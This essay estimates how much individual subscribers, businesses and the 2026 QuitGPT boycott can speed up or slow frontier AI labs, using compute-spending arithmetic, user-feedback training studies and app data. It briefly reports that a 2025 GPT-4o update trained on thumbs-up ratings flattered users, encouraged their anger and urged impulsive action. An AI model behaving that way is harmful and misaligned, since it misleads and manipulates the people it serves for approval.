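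Google and Meta can pay for AI with profits from advertising and other businesses. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) put the largest cloud companies' AI investment at nearly $700 billion for the year. Outsiders can't tell how much of this goes to frontier research. Epoch AI estimates that Google DeepMind had computing power equal to between 1 million and 2.5 million Nvidia H100 chips in late 2025. The range is wide because Google also uses its chips for its own products and cloud customers.

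Google doesn't need the $240 from a Gemini subscription to train the next Gemini. The subscription might still have some effect, because managers with a popular product have a better case for getting chips that Google could otherwise rent to Anthropic. But this effect is much weaker than the effect of a subscription at OpenAI, where revenue covers a large part of the company's costs.

Because of these differences, OpenAI and Anthropic would have to cut back long before Google and Meta if every lab lost the same share of its subscribers. A general boycott could therefore slow the labs that depend on AI customers and leave the companies with advertising profits further ahead.

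### How far one customer could move the spending

Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that Anthropic spends close to $40 billion a year on computing, and finds that this spending grows about fourfold each year. We can use these two numbers to calculate at most how much sooner a payment could make this spending happen.

Spending that starts at $40 billion a year and quadruples every year follows the curve $40 billion × 4^*t*, where *t* is the time in years. At the start of the curve, it rises at a rate of $40 billion × ln 4, or about $55 billion a year for each year that passes. (The natural logarithm of 4, written ln 4, is about 1.39.) This is an increase of about $1,760 every second. A customer who adds *D* dollars to the yearly spending moves the lab to a level that it would otherwise have reached slightly later:

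time gained = (*D* ÷ $40 billion) ÷ ln 4 years

The first column of times in the table shows the results if every dollar buys extra computing. The second shows the results if only 58 cents of each dollar does, as in Anthropic's third-quarter accounts. The last shows the results if, in addition, the lab would replace 70 percent of the lost money from savings or investors. The 70 percent figure is invented.

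| Customer | Yearly payment | Upper bound | 58 cents per dollar | 70 percent also replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subscriber | $240 | 0.14 seconds | 0.08 seconds | 0.02 seconds |
| Business | $10 million | 1.6 hours | 55 minutes | 17 minutes |
| Average top-five customer | $2.2 billion | 2 weeks | 8 days | 2.5 days |

If progress depends on all the computing the lab has ever bought, rather than on what it buys per year, a single payment moves the lab forward by (*D* ÷ $40 billion) years. This makes the times about 40 percent longer, or 0.19 seconds for the subscriber. Both estimates are upper limits on what the payment itself can buy, and they leave out any investment it attracts.

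The split between research and serving customers doesn't change the second column. If 73 percent of the extra money spent on computing goes to research, but research also gets 73 percent of the $40 billion, the proportional increase is the same. Several other things make the numbers smaller:

- A subscriber who uses Claude heavily may cost the lab most of the $240, or more. The effect also shrinks as the lab grows. Once Anthropic spends $160 billion a year, the same $240 moves its spending by at most 0.03 seconds.
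- A business that buys through a cloud marketplace loses about 16 percent of its payment to the cloud company before Anthropic can spend it. While chips are scarce, Anthropic can also sell the freed capacity to other businesses, so it may lose little revenue when this one leaves.
- A top-five customer probably gets large discounts and needs an enormous amount of computing, so less of its payment may be left for research than the average suggests. If it resells Claude inside its own product, some of its users might switch to buying from Anthropic directly.

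These times apply only to Anthropic. If a business takes its $10 million to OpenAI, the money speeds up OpenAI instead, and the industry as a whole may lose almost nothing.

The limited supply of chips reduces the effect further. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year, much more slowly than Anthropic's fourfold growth in spending. Some of Anthropic's extra spending must therefore go to higher prices or to chips that somebody else would have used. Those other users may not be rival labs, since Epoch AI finds that frontier labs don't use most of the world's AI computing. If Anthropic got chips that would otherwise have run an online shop's recommendation system, for example, frontier research would still speed up.

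### From spending to better models

More spending doesn't produce better models at a fixed rate. Kaplan (2026) writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has been the main source of growth in model capabilities in recent years. Algorithmic progress means better methods, such as ways to train an equally good model with less computing power. Jared Kaplan is Anthropic's chief science officer, so he can see data that outsiders have to estimate.

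Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. By a rough calculation, 10^26 operations would cost about $140 million, only 1.4 percent of what Anthropic spent on computing in the third quarter. A chip that performs 400 trillion useful operations a second would need about 69 million hours to do them, and the estimate assumes it rents for $2 an hour.

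So a lab like Anthropic doesn't have to wait for customers to pay for its next training run. The $10 million business pays for about 7 percent of such a run, and the average top-five customer pays enough each year for about 16 runs. But Anthropic could afford the run without either, so it's very unlikely that one customer's spending determines whether a model gets trained.

Money may still matter. Kaplan also calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, since researchers need it to find out which ideas work. The main effect of extra revenue may therefore be more experiments. A lab has to order data centers in large blocks, but it can run slightly more or fewer experiments, so small amounts of money could have a small effect on progress without triggering any big decision.

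Gan assumes that the pace of research rises with the square root of research computing. On that assumption, if a subscriber's $240 raised all of a lab's computing in proportion for a year, research computing would rise by 6 parts in a billion and the pace of research by 3 parts in a billion. The lab would gain about 0.09 seconds of progress over the year, or about 0.05 seconds if only 58 cents of each dollar went to computing.

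The square root is only a guess at how quickly the returns diminish, and labs don't agree on how to measure progress. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed using pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Kaplan published Anthropic's figures in reply. He says the measure helps forecast a model's strength after that stage, but it misses the later stage in which models learn to solve science problems and write code. Extra computing power could therefore make a model much more useful without changing its pretraining loss.

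The link between money and progress may also be getting stronger. Until recently, a lab that got more chips still needed people to design experiments and write code, and finding them takes time. AI agents can increasingly do this work, and they need more computing power. According to Rijo, Anthropic told investors in its amended prospectus that it might "imminently" meet its own definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". If research sped up in direct proportion to computing power, the subscriber's upper bound would double to about 0.19 seconds. The effect could be even larger if faster research also helped the lab find the next improvement sooner.

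## How usage shapes what labs build

A subscriber's conversations might be worth more to OpenAI than the subscription fee, a possibility raised in the 2024 forum post about cancelling ChatGPT. That depends on what the company does with them and other usage signals, such as ratings and complaints.

### From a rating to a product decision

In the year after it launched GPT-4o in May 2024, OpenAI released five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how an update reaches users:

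1. Staff train a candidate model by rewarding answers that do well on several measures, such as whether they are correct, whether they are safe and whether users like them.
2. They test the candidate on subjects such as math and coding, check its safety, and ask in-house experts to try it.
3. A small number of users get the candidate while the rest keep the old version. OpenAI compares the two groups' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices between answers shown side by side, and how they use the product. This is called an A/B test.
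4. If the results look good, OpenAI releases the new version to everyone.

Some users write to the company instead. In March 2025, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and other leaders received a wave of puzzling emails from people who had had "incredible conversations" with ChatGPT, according to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025). A business can also ask a lab's sales staff for a feature before signing a contract, and a customer that pays $10 million a year has much more bargaining power than a subscriber. Labs seldom publish such requests.

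### Whose conversations labs may train on

OpenAI trains ChatGPT on people's conversations unless they opt out, according to its *How your data is used to improve model performance*. Anthropic used to train on consumers' chats only if they had opted in. Its *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) gave existing users until October 8, 2025, to choose whether to allow training. Wheeler (2025), in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, describes the change as a move from opt-in to opt-out. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* contains its rules.

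| Lab | May train on | How a user can prevent this | Business accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Free, Plus and Pro conversations | Switch off the training setting, or use a temporary chat | Excluded, along with developer access, unless the organization opts in |
| Anthropic | Free, Pro and Max conversations, including coding sessions | Switch off the training setting | Excluded, along with developer access |
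| Google | Gemini chats while the Keep Activity setting is on | Switch off Keep Activity, or use a temporary chat | Separate terms |

Someone who has opted out by turning off Keep Activity can still give Google training data by accident. If they send feedback about an answer, even a complaint, Google may use that feedback and their chats from the last 24 hours to improve its models.

A business that pays OpenAI or Anthropic $10 million a year may provide no training text, while a person on the free plan provides some every day. Both companies limit training on business data more strictly than training on consumer data, probably because businesses asked them to. The lab can still see how much a business uses its models and whether it renews its contract.

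### Training on hearts

Meta has published unusually detailed accounts of what it does with users' reactions. Users of its assistant, Meta AI, can press and hold an answer to leave a heart, and about one answer in a thousand gets one. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) collected a million answers, 100,000 of them with hearts. At one heart per thousand answers, Meta's users must have received about 100 million answers to leave that many.

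The researchers trained one model to predict whether an answer would get a heart. They then used its predictions, together with scores for helpfulness and safety, to train the assistant. In a live test with a million prompts for each version, giving hearts a small weight in training raised the number of hearts by 9.7 percent, and a larger weight raised it by 28 percent. But the helpfulness score fell by 4 percent with the small weight and 16 percent with the larger one.

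Most of the change was in tone. The assistant became more cheerful, and it began to say goodbye too often because people tend to leave a heart at the end of a conversation. Its helpfulness score fell.

Very few people decided the outcome of this test. At one heart per thousand answers, the old version got about 1,000 hearts and the version with the small weight got about 1,097. With eight fewer hearts for the new version, the difference would no longer have been statistically significant by the usual standard. If a company strictly followed this test and had no idea how it would turn out, each heart would have at most a 1 in 115 chance of deciding between the two versions. By comparison, a subscription has about a 1 in 42 million chance of triggering a $10 billion order for computing capacity.

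The user who gives a heart only helps choose between two slightly different chatbots, and companies look at many other measures before they release a model. But a user in a test of this size is much more likely to change a product's personality than how many chips the lab buys.

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes a second, longer Meta project, covering 15 versions of a model for chatting with AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Seven of the eight versions that Meta released after the public launch increased how many people used the characters or how much they used them. The largest increases were 8.8 percent in the number of people and 19.4 percent in the amount of use.

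The version that failed was fitted too closely to data from users. Meta's model for predicting people's preferences gave it unusually high scores on conversations from the public, but lower scores than its predecessor on conversations from internal testers. When real people tried it, those who used the characters did so 2.9 percent less. Meta also found users' reactions too noisy to be the main reward in training, so it relied mostly on the judgments of trained annotators.

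OpenAI had a worse failure in April 2025, when it added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the rewards used to train a GPT-4o update. In the A/B test, users seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers thought it felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it. The updated model flattered people, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI finished releasing the update on a Friday, changed the model's instructions that Sunday and began to withdraw the update on Monday.

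The company continued to use feedback from users. According to a Wall Street Journal report reposted by Low (2025), relying more on that feedback had produced a "wow" increase in ChatGPT's daily users, and Altman wanted that benefit again without the worst of the harm. More daily users can mean more revenue and investment, so a change in a chatbot's personality might speed up the lab indirectly, even if it makes the model no more capable.

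Feedback can also improve a model. The coding tool Cursor has its own model, Composer. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe retraining it on users' responses as often as every five hours. In A/B tests, the share of its edits that users kept rose by 2.28 percent, and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13 percent. Anthropic likewise expects consumers' conversations to improve future models' coding, analysis and reasoning, though it wrote this while asking for permission to use those conversations.

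### What one more person's data adds

In the Meta study, a user who left one heart provided one in 100,000 of the positive examples. But adding that heart to the others probably had much less than 1/100,000 of their total effect, because a lab learns less from each additional example.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, measured how quickly the benefit declines. They asked a large model to choose the better of two answers up to 300,000 times, trained smaller models to predict those choices, and used the predictions to select better answers. They found that the improvement grows roughly with the square root of the logarithm of *M*, the number of comparisons:

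improvement = *c* × √(ln *M*)

Here *c* is a constant. One more comparison raises the improvement by about *c* ÷ (2*M* × √(ln *M*)). Dividing this by the total gives the share that the last comparison adds:

share added = 1 ÷ (2*M* × ln *M*)

With a million comparisons, the last one adds about one part in 28 million of the total improvement, while the average one adds one part in a million. Doubling to two million comparisons would improve the result by only 2.5 percent.

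The formula applies only if a shortage of data limits the lab. Labs also limit how far this kind of training can move a model from its starting point, because training a model too hard to raise its predicted ratings makes it worse. If that limit is the tighter one, another comparison adds nothing. The figure of one part in 28 million is only a rough guide, because hearts are not comparisons and the choices in the experiment came from a model rather than from people.

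More data may not help models predict subjective preferences. *WorldPM* (2025) used up to 15 million examples from public forums to train models to predict preferences. With more data, the models got steadily better at spotting deceptive answers, but not at predicting subjective preferences.

A lab with hundreds of millions of users also has far more conversations than it can use. Meta discards most of the conversations it collects for its character chatbots. It removes prompts that closely resemble each other and limits each character to 3 percent of the conversations it keeps. If a subscriber who asks for recipes leaves, similar questions from other users will replace theirs. That subscriber's data is almost certainly worth less to OpenAI than $240 a year, contrary to what the forum post suggested.

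A user with unusual problems is harder to replace. For one stage of training, Nie and colleagues select prompts that the model answers badly or with very uneven quality. A researcher's hard question is more likely to be selected than a request for a birthday poem. *Data Leverage* (2020) discusses "data strikes", in which people withhold or delete their data, and similarly suggests that organizers recruit heavy users, because those users' data has a disproportionate influence on a system.

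One person's influence on an update also depends on the size of the batch. Cursor collects billions of tokens, or short pieces of text, for each update. A programmer who contributed 100,000 of two billion tokens would supply one part in 20,000 of the batch. This is a large share for one person, but the update may be out of date by the end of the day.

### When large numbers of users changed a lab's plans

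ChatGPT gained a million users within five days of its release on November 30, 2022. Google declared a "code red", and its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, warned that ChatGPT could threaten the future of search (Goldman, 2025). Google already had a conversational model, LaMDA, which it had not released widely. In February 2023 it announced Bard, a chatbot built on LaMDA.

ChatGPT's popularity probably made Google release a chatbot sooner than it would have otherwise. This is good evidence that users can speed up a lab, in this case a rival of the one whose product they were using. But Google's engineers could also see how good ChatGPT was, so Google might have reacted to some extent even if ChatGPT had had far fewer users. It is also easier to release a model sooner than to invent a better one sooner.

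The protests over GPT-4o in August 2025 had a narrower effect. When OpenAI launched GPT-5, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users had grown attached to the older model and complained on social media, and within days OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers. Nobody seems to have counted the protesters, but they were surely a small fraction of ChatGPT's hundreds of millions of users.

Some people complained that GPT-5 itself was colder, too cautious and less helpful with simple tasks. In November OpenAI made it warmer, according to Search Engine Land's *OpenAI hits pause on ChatGPT ads as CEO declares a ‘code red’*. These changes affected which model people could use and how it talked to them, but there is no sign that they sped up or delayed OpenAI's next model. OpenAI later told developers that their access to the restored old model would end in February 2026, according to Ground News'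 *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*.

OpenAI's managers also worried about people using ChatGPT less. In October 2025 Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, declared a "code orange" because the new, safer version wasn't connecting with users. One goal was to increase daily users by 5 percent by the end of the year, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*.

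OpenAI CEO Sam Altman declared a "code red" on December 1. Google had released Gemini 3 two weeks earlier, and Gemini had gained 200 million users in three months, according to *OpenAI CEO declares “code red” as Gemini gains 200 million users* (Edwards, 2025). Altman delayed work on advertising, a personal assistant called Pulse, and AI agents for health and shopping, so that staff could make ChatGPT faster, more reliable and more personal.

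OpenAI's executives described the alarm's purpose differently. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, told a Fortune conference that it was meant to speed up improvement in the areas OpenAI had chosen to focus on. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, called it a "focusing effort" that the company had used several times before, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Has Declared ‘Code Red’ Multiple Times, Executive Says* (2025).

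Chen's description fits the evidence better. OpenAI moved people from some projects to others, so ChatGPT improved faster while work on agents and advertising fell behind. Altman's memo also said a new reasoning model, due the following week, already outperformed Gemini in OpenAI's own tests, so OpenAI must have built most of it before the code red. Someone who worries more about AI agents than about chatbots might consider the code red a slight improvement.

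Suppose that 200 million people moving to Gemini brought ChatGPT's next improvements forward by two months. Each person's average share would be about 0.026 seconds. The two months are invented, but the calculation shows that joining a crowd this large has as small an effect as paying for a subscription. The calculation also ignores Gemini 3's high benchmark scores, which would have alarmed OpenAI even if nobody had switched.

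### People with more than an average share

A few people can influence a lab on their own, for example by writing a benchmark, a standard test that lets developers compare models. In 2020, Dan Hendrycks and a handful of colleagues published MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects. Meta's engineers used it for their character chatbots, even though they cared more about how much people enjoyed chatting than about exam scores. They also kept some of Llama's older training data in the mix so the model would keep doing well on such benchmarks.

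This is much more influence than the same researchers could have had as subscribers. It isn't clear that this influence slowed the race, because a good test of ability also helps labs find out which methods work. A researcher who wants labs to be more careful would do better to write a test for a dangerous fault. Even then, if somebody else would have written a similar test a few months later, the researcher's only effect is that labs get the test that much sooner.

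Early users can matter if a lab's leaders listen to them. In 2022 Bill Gates challenged OpenAI to train a model that could pass an Advanced Placement biology exam, which he expected to take two or three years. OpenAI showed him one that September. Gates probably influenced what OpenAI chose to demonstrate, but the company was already building GPT-4, so he may not have made it arrive any sooner. He was also a founder of Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor at the time, so even a ChatGPT subscriber with a large online following can't expect the same attention.

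A business can go further and develop a product together with a lab. Cursor, which has bought models from frontier labs for years, says in its announcement of Composer 2.5 that it is training a model with SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Cursor can offer a partner knowledge of how programmers use AI, which is hard to buy elsewhere. Such a partnership could affect how fast a lab moves as well as what it builds, because it combines one company's chips with the other's experience. But Cursor is itself an AI developer. A business that wants its customer-service chatbot to handle refunds better is more likely to get a new feature than to change the lab's pace.

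These examples make personal influence look easier than it is, because people rarely record the attempts that fail. If nobody at a lab reads a blog post about a chatbot's mistake, the company's history won't mention it. The flattering version of GPT-4o is a rare case in which such a failure became public. Researchers at Anthropic had published tests for this kind of flattery in 2023, but OpenAI admitted after withdrawing the update that its release process included no such test. Outsiders would probably never have learned this if the update hadn't embarrassed OpenAI.

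To estimate a researcher's chance of changing a product, we would need to know how many people tried, and nobody keeps that count. Suppose labs fixed 20 problems in a year because outside researchers had published them. Each published problem would have had a one in two chance of being fixed if researchers had published 40, but only one in 200 if they had published 4,000.

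## What happened when many users left ChatGPT in 2026

At the end of February 2026, just after OpenAI made an agreement with the Pentagon, Americans began deleting the ChatGPT app at several times the usual rate. A campaign called QuitGPT had already spent about a month asking people to leave. This protest produced more data than any other by a frontier lab's customers, but many of the people who left switched to another lab's products.

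### From a donation to the Pentagon

QuitGPT began after public records showed that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife had each given $12.5 million to MAGA Inc., a political fund that supports President Trump. TechRadar's *The 'QuitGPT' movement is targeting ChatGPT with a boycott* reports that some people joined because US Immigration and Customs Enforcement was screening résumés with a tool that ran on an OpenAI model. The organizers told *Raving Against the Machine* that their first Instagram post got 20 million views.

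Anthropic then got into a dispute with the Pentagon because it refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and on Friday, February 27, OpenAI agreed to supply models for classified work instead.

A few days later, the Dutch historian Rutger Bregman made the best-known case for the boycott in the Guardian. In *Quit ChatGPT*, Bregman (2026) argues that successful boycotts have a narrow target and ask for something easy. In 1955, Black residents of Montgomery, Alabama, began a 381-day boycott of one city's bus system rather than taking on segregation as a whole. The campaign to delete Facebook failed, in his view, because leaving meant losing friends and family photos. Cancelling ChatGPT takes ten seconds, and he thinks the alternatives are at least as good.

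TechRadar disagreed that leaving was so easy, at least for people who relied on ChatGPT every day. Bregman's history is also selective, because he picks a few famous boycotts instead of comparing all the narrow, easy ones with the rest. And it took a Supreme Court ruling to end segregation on Montgomery's buses.

The organizers wanted OpenAI's executives to stop giving money to Trump and to the technology industry's political funds, and wanted the company to refuse to allow mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. Neither they nor Bregman, who uses AI tools every day, wanted to slow AI down.

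### What the organizers counted

QuitGPT's published totals grew quickly. TechRadar reported 17,000 pledges in February, and Tom's Guide's *QuitGPT is going viral* (2026) reported 700,000 later that month. Farrant's *'Cancel ChatGPT'* (2026) gives 1.5 million, FOX 4's *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal* (2026) gives 2.5 million, and Tom's Guide's *A growing youth movement wants people to delete ChatGPT* gives four million. The table compares these totals with the 900 million people who used ChatGPT each week in late February.

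| Date in 2026 | Total claimed | What it included | Compared with 900 million users |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 17,000 | Pledges by people who had cancelled or said they would | 0.002% |
| February | 700,000 | People "committed" to the boycott | 0.08% |
| March 2 | 1.5 million | Cancellations, shared messages and other actions | 0.17% |
| Early March | 2.5 million | Cancellations, pledges and shared posts | 0.28% |
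| June | 4 million | Website signatures, social media shares and app data | 0.44% |

These totals don't all measure the same thing. The article that gave the figure of 700,000 also said that tens of thousands of people had signed up to quit their subscriptions, so the larger number probably included people who had done something else. Visitors to the campaign's website could tick several boxes, only one of which was for having cancelled a subscription. Someone who signed the petition and also shared a post may have been counted twice.

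The organizers themselves estimated that they had directly caused far fewer cancellations, just over 200,000. That is less than one for every twenty of the 4.5 million people they said had joined the movement. Even so, *Raving Against the Machine* introduces the campaign as having mobilized over four million people to cancel their subscriptions.

On the day of the Pentagon deal, OpenAI announced that it had more than 50 million consumer subscribers. Mr Branding's *OpenAI Reports 900M Weekly ChatGPT Users, 50M Subscribers, 9M Paying Business Users* (2026) calculates that OpenAI had gained about 433,000 subscribers a week since the previous July. At that rate, it would replace 200,000 lost subscribers in a little over three days.

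If each of those subscribers was paying $240 a year, OpenAI lost $48 million a year, or 0.16 percent of the roughly $30 billion in revenue it was aiming for in 2026. In *How Many People Does It Take to Kill a ChatGPT?*, Alberto (2026) considers a much larger loss of 10 million users. If 5 percent of them were paying, OpenAI would lose about $10 million a month, or $120 million a year, which is only 0.4 percent of its target.

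### How many people left

The app-tracking company Sensor Tower provides the best independent evidence. *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026) reports that on Saturday, February 28, Americans deleted the ChatGPT app at about four times the previous day's rate. Over the first four days, the rate was about three times the previous month's average. *State of AI 2026* (Huang, 2026) reports that deletions peaked in the week of March 9 to 15, again at about three times the average.

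Sensor Tower published percentages rather than counts, so we can't tell from its figures how many people deleted the app. Deleting the app also doesn't cancel a subscription, and some people who delete it keep using the website.

Daily use changed much less than the deletions suggest. The number of daily ChatGPT users in the United States fell by 13 percent on that Saturday and by another 5 percent on Sunday. But Lee also reports that the number was only 2 percent below the previous week's level, so most of the drop was probably the usual weekend dip. Worldwide, daily users rose by 3 percent on Monday. U.S. downloads rose by 14 percent on Friday and fell by 13 percent on Saturday, which returned them to about Thursday's level.

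ChatGPT was losing market share well before the boycott began, which makes the boycott's effect harder to see. Alberto reports that ChatGPT's share of Americans' daily chatbot use fell from 57 percent in August 2025 to 42 percent in February 2026, or by about 2.5 points a month. Apptopia's *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026) reports a share of 38.7 percent in March. If the two sets of figures are comparable, ChatGPT lost 3.3 points that month, about 0.8 points more than the earlier trend. Those 0.8 points would include the effects of the boycott, the news about the Pentagon, and anything else that happened in March, such as Anthropic releasing new features.

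The number of subscribers would be better evidence, but OpenAI expected it to change for other reasons. At the start of the year, the company projected that subscribers to its $20 plan would fall by 80 percent as tens of millions of people moved to a cheaper plan with advertisements, according to Muppidi. A large fall in $20 subscriptions therefore wouldn't show that a boycott had worked.

Card payments suggest that OpenAI's total number of subscribers kept growing. TechCrunch's *Claude subscriptions are rising* cited the research company Indagari's analysis of transactions by about 28 million American consumers. In that analysis, OpenAI was still gaining new subscribers rapidly in early March, but we can't tell from it how many OpenAI would have gained without the protest.

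### Where the users went

Huang reports that Claude had more downloads than ChatGPT in the United States on each of the first five days of March. ChatGPT then regained the lead, but the gap stayed much narrower than before. Huang also reports that many people who deleted ChatGPT appeared to switch to Claude.

But Claude's growth began too early for OpenAI's deal to explain all of it. TechCrunch reports that the number of new users rose especially steeply between late January, when newspapers began to cover Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, and February 26, the day before OpenAI signed. Anthropic had also run Super Bowl commercials that made fun of advertisements in ChatGPT and released Claude Cowork, a tool for office tasks. Some of the new users may have been drawn by Anthropic's refusal, the commercials, or the new tool.

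The growth also continued after the protest's busiest weeks. Claude had about 75 percent more paying customers in mid-May than in January, according to Indagari data cited in The Next Web's *Claude is winning over paying consumers in a market ChatGPT has owned* (2026). ChatGPT was still better than Claude at keeping new users, though the gap was closing.

Apptopia's figures allow a rough estimate of how much of Claude's growth could have come from people leaving ChatGPT. Suppose the seven largest chatbot apps had a combined 100 daily users in the United States in February, counting a person once for each app they used.

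1. The market grew by 5 percent in March, to 105 users.
2. Claude's share rose from about 4 percent to 10 percent, so it went from 4 users to about 10.5, a gain of 6.5.
3. ChatGPT's share fell from 42 percent to 38.7 percent, so it went from 42 users to about 40.6, a loss of 1.4.

Even if ChatGPT's whole net loss of users went to Claude, it would account for only about a fifth of Claude's gain. More people may have switched than the net loss indicates, because new ChatGPT users would have replaced some of those who left. Others probably started using Claude without giving up ChatGPT.

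Many people use several chatbots. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) surveyed 237 users and found that only 17.6 percent used just one. Of the 14 who had switched to Claude as their main assistant, 11 came from ChatGPT. Fourteen is a very small sample, and the survey's respondents may be unusually keen on AI. Alberto's figure for the whole market is much lower, with about 20 percent of chatbot users having at least two of the apps in early 2026, up from 5 percent in late 2023.

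Daniel McCarthy, a marketing professor at the University of Maryland, thinks the controversy brought new people to AI. In Robert H. Smith School of Business' *New Study Finds AI Assistant Market Isn’t Zero-Sum* (2026), he says that the number of people using OpenAI's products was "basically flat" just after the deal, while Anthropic's went "way up". McCarthy and three colleagues had found a similar pattern in worldwide app data from May 2023 to December 2025, when every major model release they tracked coincided with growth across the whole market. But the market was growing anyway, so this doesn't prove that the releases caused the growth.

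Nobody seems to have counted the people who gave up AI altogether, but there can't have been enough of them to shrink the American market, which grew in March. The campaign's organizers recommended Gemini, Claude and open-source models, and didn't ask people to give up AI. By May, ChatGPT had more than 1.1 billion monthly users, Gemini had 662 million and Claude had 245 million, according to Tech Newsday's *ChatGPT falls below 50% market share, Gemini and Claude gain ground* (2026).

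### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI changed its Pentagon contract within three days. The original version, which OpenAI published in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), prohibited "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information. On March 2, OpenAI added a ban on intentionally using its system for domestic surveillance of Americans, including tracking them with personal data bought from other companies. The department also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement.

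Sam Altman admitted in a memo quoted by Fortune (2026) that OpenAI "shouldn't have rushed" and that the deal "looked opportunistic and sloppy". Public criticism probably led to the new wording, but QuitGPT was only one source of that criticism. QuitGPT's organizers also credit pressure from employees.

It's less clear how much OpenAI gave up. The new ban covers only intentional surveillance and refers to existing laws, so its effect depends largely on how the government interprets them. The Intercept (2026) found that the company's muddled explanations raised further doubts about what it would do for the government. OpenAI said the department already considered mass domestic surveillance illegal and had no plans to use the system for it. If that's true, neither side gave up much by agreeing to the change.

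Lost revenue can't have been the main reason for the change, because OpenAI announced it a week before deletions peaked, when most people who had cancelled a monthly plan hadn't yet missed a payment. Bad publicity is a better explanation. *A Political Mediation Model of Corporate Response to Social Movement Activism* (2008), by the sociologist Brayden King, examined boycotts of American companies between 1990 and 2005. It found that companies were more likely to concede when a boycott received a lot of media attention, and were more vulnerable if their reputation or sales had already declined. OpenAI was getting plenty of attention and had been losing market share for months. But King studied only boycotts that newspapers covered, so his findings don't show what a quieter campaign can achieve.

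There is no sign that OpenAI's executives promised to stop making political donations, which was the organizers' first demand. OpenAI did introduce advertising and a cheaper plan, but its forecasts show that it had planned both before the boycott grew. It released a new image model in April and its next flagship, GPT-6 Astra, by September. Nothing suggests that QuitGPT delayed either one.

In April, Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026) described worries inside OpenAI about whether it could pay for its planned AI infrastructure. The company had missed several monthly sales targets, and subscriber losses remained a problem. But the report linked the missed targets to Anthropic's gains in coding and among businesses. OpenAI had also missed its target of a billion weekly users at the end of 2025, before QuitGPT existed.

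OpenAI's revenue roughly doubled between early 2026 and the end of November. Growth stalled that autumn, but this was more than six months after deletions peaked, and OpenAI had by then won back some market share from Anthropic. The boycott may have made some customers more willing to leave, but it is hard to see any lasting effect in these numbers.

### How one participant might influence others

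A person who joins a boycott may persuade other people to join too. Suppose that each person who quits persuades an average of *r* others, and that each of them persuades *r* more. If *r* is less than 1, the total number of people who quit because of the first person's decision, including that person, is:

total = 1 ÷ (1 − *r*)

Bregman asked readers to tell at least one person why they had left. If everyone who left told exactly one person, and one in five of those people also quit, *r* would be 0.2 and each decision to leave would lead to 1.25 departures, including the first. The total would be two if *r* were 0.5 and ten if it were 0.9. If *r* were 1 or above, the boycott would keep growing until no one else was willing to join.

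Nobody has measured *r* for QuitGPT. The organizers say that every friend they told about Brockman's donation decided to switch, but people's friends are likely to share their politics. Strangers were much harder to persuade. Even if the first Instagram post had caused all 200,000 cancellations, that would be only one cancellation per 100 views.

The growth in the campaign's totals doesn't prove that people were persuading each other either. Millions of people heard about the Pentagon deal in the same few days, and many would have reacted to the news without hearing from a friend. To separate persuasion from reactions to the news, researchers could randomly choose some of the people who had quit, ask them to tell their friends, and then compare those friends with the friends of quitters who weren't asked.

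A few participants clearly influenced others. One person at the University of Edinburgh gathered 500 signatures asking the university to cancel a contract that the organizers valued at more than $1 million a year. That is about what 4,200 subscribers pay. Scott Galloway, whose February campaign had targeted several technology companies, decided to concentrate on ChatGPT, partly because of QuitGPT. The actor Mark Ruffalo's posts about the boycott received millions of likes. An ordinary subscriber can't expect to reach nearly as many people as Ruffalo, but could start a petition at work.

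Alberto considers whether a boycott might reach a tipping point, after which most of the remaining users would leave too. In an experiment that Damon Centola and colleagues published in 2018, ten groups of 20 people played a game in which they settled on a shared convention. The researchers then planted people who pushed for a different convention. When the planted people made up less than 25 percent of a group, the original convention survived, but at 25 percent the whole group switched. In one trial, four planted people converted nobody and five converted everyone.

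A quarter of ChatGPT's weekly users would have been 225 million people, 90 times the 2.5 million that QuitGPT claimed in early March. Alberto accepts that the threshold for leaving a product may be lower than a quarter. There may be no threshold at all, because the players in Centola's game needed to agree with one another, whereas someone who asks ChatGPT for a recipe gets much the same answer whether or not their friends use it.

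A user's influence on other people can also help the rival lab. Bregman asked people to try an alternative and then tell someone else why they had left. Claude rose from 124th place in Apple's US App Store on January 28 to first place on February 28, where many more people would have noticed it. A person who downloaded Claude in protest may therefore have slightly increased the chance that someone who had never heard of QuitGPT would download Claude too.

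### What the departures meant for the race

If the organizers' estimate of 200,000 cancellations is right, OpenAI lost roughly $48 million a year, or about 0.04% of the $122 billion it raised from investors in early 2026. If OpenAI burns through $40 billion in 2027, as it expects, that loss would make its money run out about ten and a half hours sooner.

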